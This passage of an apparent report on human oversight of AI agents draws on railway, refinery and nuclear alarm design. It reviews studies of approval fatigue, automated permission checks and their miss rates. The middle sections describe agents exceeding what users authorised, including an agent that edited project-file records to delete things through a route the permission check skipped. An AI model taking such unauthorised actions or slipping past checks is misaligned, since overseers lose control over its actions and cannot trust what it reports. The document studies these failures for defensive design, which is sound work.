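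How quickly people stop paying attention to such alerts is less certain. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the American rail safety regulator, funded pilot studies in a locomotive simulator to test whether drivers respond less to sounds they hear too often. The studies did not find this effect. They included only a few drivers, and a simulator session can't reproduce years of pressing the same button, so the result is weak evidence that habituation is harmless. It suggests that habituation isn't immediate or universal.

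### How Britain's Automatic Warning System works

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) is closer to an approval prompt because it responds to something on the line ahead. Magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, trigger a sound in the cab. If the signal is green, the driver hears a bell or chime and doesn't have to act. If it is any other colour, a horn sounds and the driver has two to three seconds, depending on the train, to press a button before the brakes apply automatically. Pressing it silences the horn, prevents the braking and changes a small disc on the desk to a yellow and black pattern, as a reminder that the driver has acknowledged a warning.

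The same horn sounds for three different signals. On a line with four-aspect signals, two yellow lights mean the next signal is also at caution, one yellow means the driver should be ready to stop at the next signal, and red means stop. Once the driver presses the button, AWS does nothing more, even if the train doesn't slow down.

This made more sense on the lines AWS was designed for. Railways first used it with semaphore signals, which have mechanical arms, and only later used it widely with three- and four-colour lights. On a busy modern line, a driver may follow another train through one yellow signal after another, pressing the button each time. Nearly every press is correct, since the driver has seen the signal and is already slowing down. But after enough repetition, the driver can start pressing the button without looking at the signal.

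Railways then gave the horn more meanings, including speed restrictions and some level crossings. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, examined whether these extra uses could lead drivers to respond wrongly. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, argues that a driver's performance depends heavily on context. Drivers will probably respond differently to a horn that usually means the train in front is a little slow than to one that almost always means danger.

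In August 2007, a train driver near Didcot passed a yellow signal and then a red one. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) concluded that the driver had most likely expected the yellow signal to change to something less restrictive, lost focus, and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal's colour. The driver was awake and quick enough to stop the brakes from applying, but didn't know what the signal was showing.

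### The acknowledged warning at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided head-on with an express. Thirty-one people died and more than 500 were injured. The commuter train's Automatic Warning System (AWS) was working. It sounded a horn for the red signal, and the driver acknowledged the horn, so the system did not apply the brakes.

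Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought the most probable explanation was that the driver believed the signal allowed the train to proceed. He did not attribute the mistake simply to carelessness. The driver had qualified only about two weeks earlier, the signal was hard to see, and the sun was low and bright. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

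The horn sounded the same for red and yellow lights, so it couldn't have corrected the driver if they had mistaken the red light for a yellow one. Nobody can know whether the press was a reflex, since the driver died. The accident is better evidence of a design fault, which let a driver switch off the automatic brake without having read the signal correctly.

Accident reports also give a lopsided picture of how drivers behave, because investigators study the rare button press that preceded a disaster, not the huge number made by drivers who then braked correctly. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) probably prevented many accidents by alerting drivers to signals they would otherwise have missed. So repeated warnings can keep helping people who are mostly paying attention, but a railway can't safely let drivers cancel its last protection by acknowledging a warning.

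### Train protection that checks the train's speed

After Ladbroke Grove, Britain introduced train protection that doesn't depend on the driver acknowledging a warning. The Office of Rail and Road's *Train Protection Systems* explains that, under the regulations, the brakes must apply automatically if a train passes certain stop signals without permission or approaches certain places too fast. In practice, operators need at least the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS).

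TPWS has transmitters at the signal and, at many signals, another set on the approach. The transmitters at the signal stop any train that passes it at red. On the approach, equipment on the train measures how long the train takes to travel between two points and applies the brakes if it is going too fast. The driver can't prevent this by pressing a button in time. A train may still pass the red signal, but TPWS is designed to stop it before it reaches another train's path.

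Wilson writes in *Taking control* that TPWS has helped greatly reduce the risk from trains passing red signals. But it is not fail-safe and doesn't enforce the maximum speed along the whole line. Drivers have also occasionally reset it after an emergency stop and driven on without speaking to the signaller, so a person can acknowledge and dismiss even this protection. Britain is gradually introducing the European Train Control System, which supervises speed continuously.

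*In Cab Warning Systems* (2021), by the Canadian railway research laboratory CaRRL, describes a similar progression in trains. Second-generation systems brake if the driver fails to acknowledge a warning, and third-generation systems also monitor the train's speed and brake if it is too high. The paper also reports concerns that successive upgrades had left drivers with a confusing collection of controls and displays.

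An agent's developer can follow the same principle by keeping other limits in force after a person approves an action. For example, the rule against tenfold price changes should still hold back the mailbox agent's cancellations after the manager has approved them. In many products, though, approval lifts the restriction. This is reasonable when the person has read the request, but when they haven't, it repeats the weakness of AWS.

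### The alarms at Milford Haven

Operators in a process plant face many more kinds of warning than a train driver. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. About five hours after the storm, a pipe in that system failed, and roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none of them seriously.

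The official investigation found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond, which is about twice as long as a British train driver gets just to press a button.

The number of alarms was only part of the problem. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists the false valve indication and control screens that gave no proper overview of the process. The operators saw many separate symptoms, but no screen showed plainly that liquid was entering part of the plant faster than it was leaving. Urgent alarms were hard to pick out because the alarms were poorly prioritised. Managers and operators kept trying to run the unit when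 they should have shut it down.

A driver who cancels the AWS horn by reflex has time to look at the signal but may not use it. At Milford Haven, even attentive operators couldn't have investigated every alarm. Training people to concentrate harder may help the driver a little, but it doesn't help someone who has five seconds to diagnose a fault. Nor does it help an agent's overseer who returns to a long queue of prompts that each describe a single email without showing what the agent is doing overall.

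### How many alarms an operator can handle

The lessons of Milford Haven listed by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, include that plants should document the responses operators need to make and limit alarms to what one operator can effectively monitor. Two widely used documents develop these ideas: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

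Both start from the rule that every alarm must require the operator to do something. A message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. If operators can't say what they would do when an alarm sounds, engineers should remove or redesign it. The rule makes each alarm more informative, because operators who hear one know they have to act.

EEMUA 191 also gives benchmarks for the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal running. The last two columns convert them into approval prompts:

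| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's assessment | Prompts per hour | Prompts per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | More than 60 | More than 480 |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding | 30 | 240 |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 12 | 96 |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Fewer than 6 | Fewer than 48 |

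ISA-18.2 gives similar figures, with about six alarms an hour as very likely acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. Averages can hide dangerous bursts, so the standard also defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that plants be in flood less than about 1% of the time. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes.

### What happens when people get fewer alarms

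Some of the clearest measurements of alarm reduction come from hospitals, where monitor alarms sound so often that nurses stop responding to many of them. In a project reported in 2014, staff at Boston Medical Center silenced heart monitor alarms for minor, self-correcting changes and made some of the remaining alarms more urgent, so that a nurse had to attend to them. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no resulting harm to patients.

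This shows that an institution can remove most of its alarms without an obvious loss of safety. It is weaker evidence that nurses caught more emergencies, because such emergencies are rare and the project compared the same ward before and after the change. Plants have the same difficulty, since they can count alarms every day but may wait years for an accident that a better alarm system would have prevented.

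In a 1995 laboratory experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues had people work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants roughly matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were genuine. If the manager treats prompts in the same way, removing the harmless ones should make the manager more likely to read the rest properly. But the experiment didn't test rates as low as those for most agent prompts, where one in several hundred may need a refusal.

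The alarm rule can help a developer decide which prompts to remove. Before adding a prompt, the developer should be able to describe a realistic case in which the manager would refuse. There may be no such case for a routine reply confirming a delivery date the manager has already accepted, and a log entry would be enough. For a cancellation, the prompt could state the reason for refusing, such as "refuse if the supplier has quoted a different unit". A prompt that people nearly always approve may still be worth keeping if the rare refusal prevents a large loss, so the developer shouldn't judge a prompt by its approval rate alone.

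### What a response proves

A click on "approve" could come from someone who has thought carefully about the request, or from someone who hasn't read it. It could even come from a script. Developers who want to rely on the click need to know which of these they are ruling out:

| What the overseer's response should prove | Nearest older example | How it can mislead | A better test for an agent's overseer |
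|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is present | Dead man's pedal | A limp leg or a flagstick holds it down | A check at an unpredictable time that requires the person to sign in |
| The person is awake | Vigilance device | Pressing becomes a habit | A short time limit, at irregular intervals |
| The person is informed | AWS button | The driver presses it without reading the signal | A question about what the agent is doing now |
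| The person is exercising judgement | A plant operator's response to an alarm | The operator silences it without working out the cause | A planted request that the person ought to refuse |

Better sensors help mainly with the first two. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has sponsored work on cameras and other sensors that continuously monitor train drivers for signs of fatigue, distraction or inattention. Such a system could warn a drowsy driver without waiting for a timer to run out. But even when a camera shows that someone is looking at a screen, they may misunderstand what is on it.

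A mental exercise has a similar limit, because it shows only that the driver can think. Someone can solve a small puzzle without knowing the colour of the next signal. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a standard alerter with a simple thinking task during day and night sessions. Only four university students took part in this first phase, too few to establish which works better.

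A question has to concern the work itself to show whether the purchasing manager is informed. Before approving a batch of cancellations, the manager might have to enter the price per part from the supplier's list. The manager couldn't answer correctly from habit, and looking up the figure could reveal that the list gives prices per hundred. The screen mustn't display the agent's figure beside the question, or the manager will copy it.

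A well-informed manager can still make a poor decision, so testing their judgement requires some requests that should be refused. Planted faults do this, but they also cause the false alarms already described, so they can't be used all the time. A check that someone is present can run constantly. A factory might therefore pause the agent whenever nobody has responded for twelve hours, ask the manager a question about the work before large cancellations, and plant a bad request every few weeks. A renewal request every twelve hours wouldn't be enough alone because, like a vigilance device with a very long timer, it only checks that someone is responding.

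### Why six prompts an hour is only a rough guide

The plant benchmarks suggest that one person should receive fewer than about six approval prompts an hour, and twelve at most. At an invented but plausible pace of one action every ten seconds, Codex's earlier rate of one interruption every 14 actions would produce about 26 prompts an hour. With automatic review, which interrupts once every 3,300 actions, the user would get one prompt about every nine hours. The six-prompt figure covers all of a person's agents combined, so a manager with three agents could accept only about two prompts an hour from each.

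Six is probably a generous figure for the manager. A plant operator has no other job to do and should have a documented response for each alarm, while the manager has other work and may need to read an email thread and a price list before answering. If a proper review takes three minutes, six prompts an hour take 18 minutes, twelve take 36, and 30 would take 90.

Prompts also differ from alarms in that most concern harmless actions and the expected answer is yes, while a good alarm means that something is wrong and the operator has to act. People may therefore become careless with prompts that arrive no faster than the alarms plant operators can handle. But an agent can usually wait for an answer, while a vessel keeps filling, so a manager can review low-risk prompts together at a convenient time. The benchmarks are based largely on industrial experience and expert judgement, and no experiment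 has established that six prompts an hour is safe and twenty is not.

An hourly average is especially misleading for an agent that works while its overseer is away. If the mailbox agent raises one prompt an hour from 5 p.m. on Friday until 8 a.m. on Monday, it stays far below the benchmark all weekend, but the manager arrives to find 63 prompts waiting. If each takes three minutes to review properly, clearing them will take just over three hours.

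## What people and automated checks catch when agents ask for permission

People can approve an agent's permission prompts without reading them, much as some train drivers learned to cancel a warning without looking at the signal. Anthropic tested how often this happens and compared people with auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

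The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow from those counts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their catch rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. The commands that got past the software probably looked more ordinary to people too. A second reviewer would be more useful if they knew something the first one didn't. Someone who caught half of auto mode's misses would have raised the share blocked to 94.5%.

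### Would real developers do better than the testers?

The testers had little to lose if a command wiped a database in somebody else's test environment. A developer working on a real project has more reason to read the prompt and knows more about what the command could destroy.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt carefully, or that all of them read about one prompt in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing overseers well, but not the second.

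The experiment also counted only the harmful commands caught, so someone who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. A full comparison needs the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode each blocked. Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but gives no equivalent figure for the testers.

Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, and the drop is much steeper than the one Mackworth found with his clock. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same testers as they tired. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

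Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Even so, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Auto mode therefore probably does catch more obvious dangers than developers do, even if their exact catch rate differs from the testers'. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed in a blog post that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

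### Approvals, plans and harm in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts asking permission for an action, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most commands are safe, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

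A plan may be easier to judge because, like a batch of actions held for review, it shows a whole piece of work at once. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch dangerous ones. Measuring that rate would require planting bad plans, as Anthropic did with commands. The agent could also depart from a good plan after the user approves it.

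Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

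Users chose their own mode, though, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is safer for any given task.

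The difference could also come from how sessions are flagged. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 159 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 417 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. The usage data is therefore much weaker evidence for auto mode than the experiment is.

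### The stress test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues reported a far worse result for auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 requests with clear goals but often vague limits. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one case, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contained jobs with very similar names, which the agent had to leave alone. Fixed rules determined which targets each request covered.

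The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Auto mode missed some actions because it doesn't check edits to project files. The agent made 93 of its changes this way, and the 51 that were unauthorised all went through. Exempting these edits makes sense for source code, but in the stress test the project files also recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record instead.

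Auto mode also missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did examine, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones. These actions were harder to judge than the planted commands in the August experiment. Deleting a single branch is routine, and may be wrong only because the branch belongs to a colleague. Auto mode doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it often lacked the information to determine who owned what. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when the request was broadest, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

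In March, Anthropic itself estimated a 17% miss rate, based on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 17% directly with their 81%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their figure describes performance on hard requests rather than a typical user's experience.

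The test had other limits. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, on simulated systems, with one Claude model as the agent. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. No human reviewers took the same test, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. A developer who knew which jobs were their own might well have caught mistakes that auto mode couldn't.

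For the purchasing manager, the stress test is more relevant than the August experiment. Cancelling an order is an ordinary action for a purchasing agent, and this cancellation is wrong only because of a price-list error that doesn't appear in the cancellation itself.

### What has changed since the stress test

Anthropic has since given auto mode more information about the code it protects. For example, the check now receives the current state of the files before a command runs that could discard unsaved work. The check also has clearer rules about where confidential data may go. But none of the changes Anthropic describes would identify who owns a computing job.

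The stress test's percentages may be out of date, but ordinary edits to project files still skip the check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, confirms this for Claude Code version 2.1.288, released several months after the stress test. However, auto mode doesn't automatically approve changes to certain protected files, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

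Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. Auto-review therefore reduced the success rate by more than auto mode did, but more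 attempts still succeeded. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on what it has to catch:

| Test of auto mode | Published in 2026 | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside (Anthropic) | March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
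| Synthetic attacks, after improvements (Apollo Research) | August | Not stated | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous planted commands (Anthropic) | August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent going too far (Anthropic) | March | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, examined actions only (Ji and colleagues) | April | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | April | 142 | 81.0% |

Differences between versions may explain some of this variation, but it is fairly clear that auto mode does well when a command looks dangerous in itself and much worse when the danger depends on exactly what the user meant.

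### People supervising an everyday assistant

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who, like the purchasing manager, did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or adding $12 travel insurance.

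One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the task was much easier. The participants had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third were excessive, so refusing was routine.

A second group had help from a model that allowed some actions and escalated the rest to them. The model escalated all seven excessive actions, but the participants approved 46.1% of them. Even when an automated check escalates every bad action, its protection still depends on people rejecting those actions.

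The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. In total, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan can't say why they approved so many, and the comparison is imperfect because participants who chose "never" didn't see those requests. All three groups reported feeling in control, so an overseer's confidence is a poor measure of protection.

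Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't require it, so some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who approved the insurance may have wanted it, and 88.2% of participants who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The results therefore measure how well people hold an agent to its original instructions, which isn't quite the same as how well they prevent harm.

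### Planning with an agent and watching it work

Smaller studies are more encouraging about involving people while an agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into steps users can inspect and change, and reports that users found errors that a review at the end would have missed.

Live monitoring also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites on a person's behalf. Some of the websites used designs that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen. They were willing to delegate routine steps but wanted to make important decisions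 themselves, especially financial ones that would be hard to reverse.

Experienced developers often begin overseeing an agent before it starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers restricted the agent in advance, worked out plans with it, monitored it, and reviewed its code afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

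Such shortcuts can leave people too confident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. A company therefore can't predict how many reviewers it will need from an agent's accuracy alone.

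### From minutes to days

Most of these tests were short. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes on average. The 127 completed sessions in the stress test took 371 minutes in total, just under three minutes each. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how experienced developers supervise coding agents, used 40-minute sessions. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering agents over longer periods, but its experiments did not include live human steering, which the paper leaves for future work.

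The longest run described in any detail was at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that an agent worked in auto mode from ten at night until five in the morning and produced three code changes for review. This shows that the arrangement can be useful, but nobody measured what auto mode missed during the night. Nuro's overnight agents also work towards a numerical score that measures their progress, and there is no such score for managing a supplier mailbox.

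Good evidence from short coding sessions shows that people who answer many permission prompts miss most planted dangers, and that an automated check catches far more of the obvious ones than they do. The evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions is weaker, because it comes from rejection rates. None of these studies tested people or automated checks on an agent that ran for days.

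A longer run gives the agent more chances to do something that the check misses. If the check has an independent 89% chance of catching each dangerous action, and an agent attempts ten in a week, the chance of stopping all ten is about 31%. At six prompts an hour, the manager would reach 50 prompts in a little over eight hours. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether the manager's attention would recover overnight, so we don't know if he or she would start the next morning at 17% or 5%.

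Even enthusiastic users of auto mode make an exception for the kind of work the mailbox agent does. The Nuro engineer uses it for all of his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

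## Can a person step in soon enough?

If a bad action gets past both the automated check and the approval prompt, the overseer can still limit the damage by correcting it quickly. The time this takes is the intervention latency, the sum of five stages:

L = t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect)

The correction works only if L is shorter than H, the time from the start of the fault until the harm becomes irreversible.

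Suppose the mailbox agent wrongly cancels an order, and the supplier will sell the parts to someone else after two hours. The purchasing manager takes 20 minutes to notice, 10 to understand what happened, 5 to decide and 5 to get through to the supplier, who needs another 15 to reinstate the order. L is 55 minutes, so the manager saves the order with 65 minutes to spare.

### Why the average response time misleads

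Suppose the manager corrects nine mistakes out of ten within 30 minutes, but is asleep for the tenth and takes 12 hours. The average is at most 99 minutes, which is within the two-hour limit, yet the factory loses one order in ten. A colleague who always takes 110 minutes has a worse average but never loses an order. The number of lost orders depends on how often L exceeds H, which the average doesn't show.

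Slow human responses are common when an agent runs continuously. A manager who is reachable for 50 hours a week is unreachable for the other 118, so if the agent's faults are spread evenly over the week, about 70% of them will start in those hours.

People at their posts also respond slowly, especially when they have to work out what is wrong. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) cites a 1983 estimate that operators in nuclear control rooms had a 90% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly if they had 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they had 40.

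### How railways work backwards from the danger

A train driver's reaction is only a small part of the time it takes to stop a train. If the train is moving at speed v and the brakes start to work after t seconds, it first covers a distance of vt. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a):

d = vt + v²/(2a)

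The train, at 40 metres a second (144 km/h) with a five-second delay and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², travels 200 metres before the brakes work and about 1,140 metres afterwards, or about 1,340 metres in all. A driver who reacted instantly would save only the first 200 metres. At twice the speed, the total is almost 5 kilometres, because the braking distance quadruples. Drivers usually can't see that far, so the railway has to warn them about dangers out of sight.

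The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates when to warn the driver by starting at the danger point and working backwards. According to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the train's computer works out how fast the train could be going at each point on the approach and still stop in time under emergency braking, allowing for the slope, wet rails and variation in the brakes. It then adds the time the brakes take to build up and a margin for errors in the measured speed. This gives the last point at which the computer can leave the braking to the driver, and if the train passes it, the computer applies the brakes.

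The warnings come before it. On a passenger train, the driver gets a first indication to brake 13 seconds before the automatic intervention. After nine of those seconds, a driver who hasn't slowed down is over the permitted speed, and a more insistent warning follows. The agency's worked examples show how much distance this takes:

| Train | Speed | First indication to stopping point | Time allowed for the driver | Distance covered in that time |
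|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 7,513 m | 13 s | 1,083 m |
| Conventional passenger | 160 km/h | 2,107 m | 13 s | 578 m |
| Freight with slow-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 2,189 m | 23.7 s | 658 m |

The freight driver gets more time because the brakes take longer to respond. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) keeps the same sequence of limits for a later version of the specification.

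Thirteen seconds is enough because the automatic brake system brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond in time. It would be far too short if safety depended on every driver responding. Engineers are much more cautious about the brake than about the driver. The high-speed example uses a deceleration that the train would fail to reach on dry rails in only one emergency stop in a billion.

A developer could plan an agent's warnings in the same way. If a supplier releases cancelled parts at noon and needs an hour to reinstate an order, somebody has to request it by eleven. If the manager needs 40 minutes to understand the problem and decide, the alert has to arrive by 10:20. If nobody has answered the alert by eleven, software can ask the supplier to hold the parts. The noon deadline is the weak point of this plan, because it is harder to predict how long a supplier will wait than how a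 train will brake.

### When a chemical plant can rely on an operator

Safety analysts in process plants decide in advance whether to *credit* an operator's response to an alarm, which means counting it as protection when they estimate accident risk. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out as one safety function, so a correct response gives no protection if the valve the operator turns is jammed.

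Process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello add up the time an operator needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and do it. The total must fit within the maximum allowable response time, which ends when a correction can no longer prevent the accident. They want this limit to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. They also usually want the limit to be no more than half the time the process allows, to leave a margin for error.

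Their standard allowance for the decision alone is 5 minutes in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. Both figures assume a clear alarm, staff close by and a troubleshooting guide. An operator who has to diagnose a new fault from scratch gets no credit. Many agent failures would be new in this way. For example, nobody had written a guide for an agent that confuses prices per part with prices per hundred.

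Two of their other rules are relevant to agents. If operators find problems by walking around the plant every four hours, analysts have to allow at least four hours for detection, even though an operator might arrive sooner. A manager who reads the log once a day should likewise allow a full day. Analysts also can't count on operators to correct their own mistakes, because the cause, such as tiredness or a gap in knowledge, may still be there. A manager who wrote a careless instruction may read the agent's log with the same misunderstanding.

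Bridges and colleagues assume that an operator who meets all these conditions will still fail on one alarm in ten. HSE guidance gives the same figure as typical, and one in a hundred as the best that plants can achieve.

Drills suggest that a failure rate of one in ten is realistic for well-prepared staff. At three companies, supervisors handed operators cards describing a critical alarm and timed their responses. The operators passed all 98 tests, taking between 2 and 7 minutes on average when they had between 10 and 30. With only 98 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The tests also didn't measure whether operators would notice an alarm, because supervisors handed them the cards.

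If a hazard develops too fast for an operator to respond, the plant needs an automatic shutdown, or trip. Plants often have both an alarm and a trip, as the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes. The alarm sounds first, the trip follows if the process keeps drifting, and the unsafe limit lies beyond both. The alarm is still useful because an operator can recognise a faulty sensor and prevent a needless shutdown, which the trip can't do.

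### Why nuclear plants allow half an hour

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter. Under its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes without any operator action. Faults that need a faster response should trigger the safety systems automatically.

ONR describes the half hour as a design principle, based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The figure doesn't come from measurements of how long operators need. The rule ensures that engineers build safety systems large enough to cope in the meantime.

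Operators may act sooner, for example to start a safety system that has failed to start. But they shouldn't be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. The half hour starts when the operators get the signal, and it covers only detecting, diagnosing and planning. Carrying out the action takes more time, and the equipment then needs time to affect the plant. The safety case has to show that the operators will finish while there is still time for the equipment to make the plant safe.

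ONR accepts shorter times for some jobs, and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, can see when something is wrong, and can respond simply by stopping. A programmer watching a coding agent edit a file is in a similar position. The purchasing manager who opens the mailbox on Monday morning has hundreds of messages to make sense of and several possible explanations to consider, and so is more like the reactor operator.

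### Two late warnings over Überlingen

Aircraft leave much less time to step in than reactors. Air traffic control centres have conflict alerts that warn a controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. The controller then has to radio a crew, who have to respond. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is on board and alerts the pilots directly, so its warnings can come later. At cruising height, it typically warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an instruction to climb or descend about 35 seconds before.

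On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the times to the second:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
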